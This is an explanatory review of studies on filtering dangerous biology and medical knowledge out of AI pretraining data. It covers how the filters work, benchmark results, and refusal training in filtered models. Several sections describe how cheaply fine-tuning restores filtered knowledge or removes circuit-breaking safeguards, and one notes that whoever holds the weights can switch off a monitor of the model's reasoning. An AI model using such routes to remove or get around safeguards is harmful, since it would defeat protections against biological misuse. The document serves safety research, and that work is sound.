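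The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidates from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects, then checked each one again for relevance to biological risk. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way, using almost no compute. In a test on labeled documents, the list caught 98% of those on the unwanted subjects, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

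The second stage corrects some of these false alarms by running a small classifier on each flagged document and restoring the ones it labels harmless. The researchers compared a strong filter, which deletes everything the list flags, with a weak filter, which adds the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens of training. The weak filter deleted 5% of the documents in that last part, which contains many scientific papers, and the strong filter deleted 9%.

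### What the filtered models still knew

The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions, such as which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model can do well on it without knowing much biology, because always choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they didn't show the options together but checked which of the four answers the model considered most likely. Chance is 25% in both versions:

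| Pretraining data | Options shown | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance when they couldn't compare the answer options, but removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they could. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at choosing between options rather than knowledge of viruses. Practice on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop.

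Neither filter clearly harmed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model correctly answered fewer than half of the dangerous-knowledge questions, so it had learned little that a filter could have kept out.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed them into the last part of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the text made the models more attuned to biology and so better at guessing. In fine-tuning, replacing bad answers with good ones often worked better than deleting them, but correct answers give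 the model something useful to learn, unlike false papers.

### Fine-tuning the biology back in

To test how long the filtered models would stay ignorant of the unwanted subjects, the researchers fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers about those subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining.

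Models pretrained without the dangerous knowledge also still lacked it after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Many people fine-tune models for innocent reasons, and they could remove this kind of safeguard by accident.

The 305 million tokens are about 3,000 times the 100,000 that undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with medicine. But Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked larger models factual questions, so neither number measures the strength of filtering in general.

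Training on even 305 million tokens costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone with a suitable dataset could undo this filter for less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. However, that sum includes the cost of writing the questions, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public collection. Truly dangerous instructions would be harder to find, but nobody has measured how much this would slow an attacker.

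### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a question about each. The questions were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking made the models much worse at answering these questions, even when they were given an abstract containing the answer, so it is a useful addition to filtering. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

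The researchers argue that a person who can find the right text for the model could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when a capable model can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds, a case this test did not cover.

Rathi and Radford give another reason to filter pretraining data, even if the model can look things up. A model that wasn't trained on a subject has to reason about it at length in text, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only if the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning, because someone who has downloaded the model can turn the monitor off.

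### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes experiments in which Anthropic compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least compute searched for the names of dangerous things, and the one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written rules.

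One method, holdout loss, flags documents that a model trained on harmful text predicts much better than an ordinary model does. Like the scores based on gradients and activations, it relies on how models process a document. On documents written by a language model for the purpose, holdout loss was less accurate than the Claude judge (F1 score of 0.96) and a small fine-tuned classifier (0.94).

The judge would have been too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small classifier, with and without the judge as a second check. Adding the judge made the filter ineffective, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents on which the judge had done so well. A filter's accuracy on test documents can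 therefore be a poor predictor of what a model learns from the filtered data.

Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. The drop is well outside the margin of error, but the unfiltered model scored only nine points above chance. Scores on chemistry, biology, code and prose did not fall significantly. The researchers drew on a larger pool of text so that the filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one.

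They didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, and neither team tested refusals. O'Brien and colleagues did no chat training, so their models had never learned to refuse anything.

### Can a model refuse what it never learned?

Rathi and Radford tested this in two ways. They first fitted a linear probe to the activations of each filtered and unfiltered model to separate medical tokens from others. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models. The deficit was largest for small models trained with token filtering, and it was smaller in larger models.

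A probe can find a distinction that the model doesn't use, so the second test was more realistic. The researchers fine-tuned their chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions and to answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked the models' replies to new questions of both kinds.

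The model trained with token removal, which replaces every medical token with a placeholder, learned the rule best. It refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which keeps medical tokens as context, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

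So a model that doesn't know a subject isn't necessarily worse at refusing questions about it. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions, which is poor for a model trained to refuse them. With more refusal training, it might have caught up.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tokens

Rathi and Radford think the model learns to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. "Catheter" and "botulism" would both be unfamiliar, so the model could refuse both without having learned what either means. Toxicity is different because an insult consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model trained without toxic text learns the words but not how people use them to hurt each other.

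If this explanation is right, filtered models should have trouble making distinctions within medicine, where everything is unfamiliar to them. To test this, the researchers fitted probes to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The probes on filtered models did poorly, as predicted.

The explanation also fits the difference between token removal and loss masking. A model trained with loss masking reads "catheter" thousands of times and uses it to predict the words that follow, so the token is not really unfamiliar. With token removal, the model hardly ever sees it.

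The document-filtered model fits this explanation less well. It was trained on much less medical text than the unfiltered model, and a probe on its activations could still identify medical tokens, yet it also refused ordinary requests. Medical sentences scattered through the remaining documents may have made familiar and unfamiliar text harder for it to distinguish. But that can't be the full explanation, because the unfiltered model had no such distinction and handled ordinary requests better.

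A more direct test would be to ask the model about a harmless subject equally rare in its training data, such as an obscure programming language. If the model refuses those questions too, it has learned to refuse what it doesn't recognize. If it answers them, it has learned something about medicine in particular.

A filtered model should be good at refusing a whole topic but bad at judging which questions within it are dangerous. For example, it could decline every question about viruses but might not be able to tell a question about flu vaccines from one about making flu more contagious. This hardly matters while the model knows nothing about either. It could matter when a user pastes a paper into the prompt, because the model can then use the information without being able to judge how dangerous it is. This prediction is an inference from two separate experiments, one on biology and one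 on medicine, and no study has combined them.

### Using a filtered model to score the next dataset

If developers filter dangerous knowledge out of each model's pretraining data and then use that model to score data for the next one, the scoring model will lack the knowledge that the filter is meant to find. No published experiment tests what happens then, so the following is inferred from Rathi and Radford's probes.

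A model pretrained on filtered data would probably work well enough for removing a broad subject. Its activations still separate medicine from other text, and the separation improves with model size, so a probe on those activations could keep filtering out medical text as a whole.

A filtered model would be much less useful for choosing between pages on the same subject. Suppose a developer wants to keep pages about vaccine safety and remove pages about making viruses spread more easily. Finding a direction for the second topic requires activations that differ between the two, and the neurology test suggests that a filtered model's activations might barely differ. The filtered model's own answer about viruses could also be nonsense, which would make it a poor basis for comparison when using projection difference.

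A company could solve this by keeping an unfiltered model in-house for scoring, but it would have to train and guard a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The method adds small modules to a model and assigns each one a subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Deleting that module afterward removes most of the model's ability in virology.

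In models with 800 million parameters, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering the data. It took one training run, whereas filtering needed five, one for each combination of subjects the researchers wanted. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens was also roughly as ineffective at restoring the missing abilities as it was in filtered models. A developer could score data with the virology module in place and release the model without it, although Roland and colleagues did not try this.

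### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering out biology text made models durably ignorant of it, while in Maini and colleagues' experiments, filtering out harmful text made refusals slightly less durable. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by separating knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. Knowledge consists of precise facts that only a few documents contain, but a model can pick up a propensity without such facts, from almost any text or a few examples in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that bad data can make models better only with respect to propensities.

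The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but add that filtering has not produced durable safeguards for niche scientific topics either. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, though companies disclose too little about their filters for anyone to say why.

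The experiments on toxic text support only part of the hypothesis. Filtering made Longpre and colleagues' models less toxic, so it can weaken a propensity. But it did not stop Maini and colleagues' models from losing their refusals during fine-tuning.

The distinction would be more useful as a matter of degree, which seems to depend on how much of the remaining data could teach the same thing. Pages on unrelated topics, such as cooking, almost never reveal which mutation lets a virus infect a new host, but any page on which someone follows instructions can teach compliance. Many dangerous abilities fall in between. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking, since knowing how to attack a computer system is closely tied to knowing how to defend one.

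This also suggests why filtering out a niche topic might fail. If a model knows virology in general and lacks knowledge of only one virus, it may need very few examples to learn about that virus.

### Undoing a filter for about $80

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, published the most systematic test so far of how long such gaps in a model's knowledge last. They used protein language models, which treat a protein's amino acids much as other language models treat words. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, and biologists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually release them with open weights, and the standard safeguard is to filter viruses out of the training data.

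The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. They then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

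The gap therefore widened with model size, as it had in medicine. Roland and colleagues found the same for virology and other technical subjects in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Three groups using different data have now reported this trend, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about filtering.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, which restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU and cost $47 to $79. For human-infecting viruses and influenza A, the 650-million-parameter model had caught up by the researchers' first check, after about $2 of computing. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced accuracy on other proteins.

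The largest filtered model regained part of the ability even without viral data. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins improved its predictions about viral mutations enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained between the two fine-tuned models. On a separate set of viral measurements, fine-tuning the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

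*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Simple linear probes could extract dangerous signals from the models' activations without fine-tuning the models.

Spending the $80 restores only what the filter removed. An unfiltered model of this kind may not be very dangerous, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that their tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the total loss in the largest model's ability to fill in viral proteins. Filtering barely changed that model's predictions about mutations in the influenza family.

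The experiment also assumes that the attacker has the missing data. That is realistic for proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but less so for detailed weapons instructions. The researchers trained only one model per condition, for less than a third as many steps as the original versions. The filter's effect was still growing when training ended, so full training might have produced a larger gap.

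Restoring the missing knowledge takes more resources in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. They found that the amount of fine-tuning data needed for recovery, as a share of the pretraining data, grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. The results differ partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning made up a smaller share of it, while Maiwald and colleagues' protein models were all trained on the same amount of data.

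In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with medicine, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000, as models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters. Each token takes about nine times as much computing in the larger model, so the total computing needed still rose about sevenfold. With their added suppression steps, the number of tokens increased with model size, from 390,000 to about two million. Even that is little training, so a developer who wants to keep an ability from a determined user has to restrict access to the model's weights or to the missing data.
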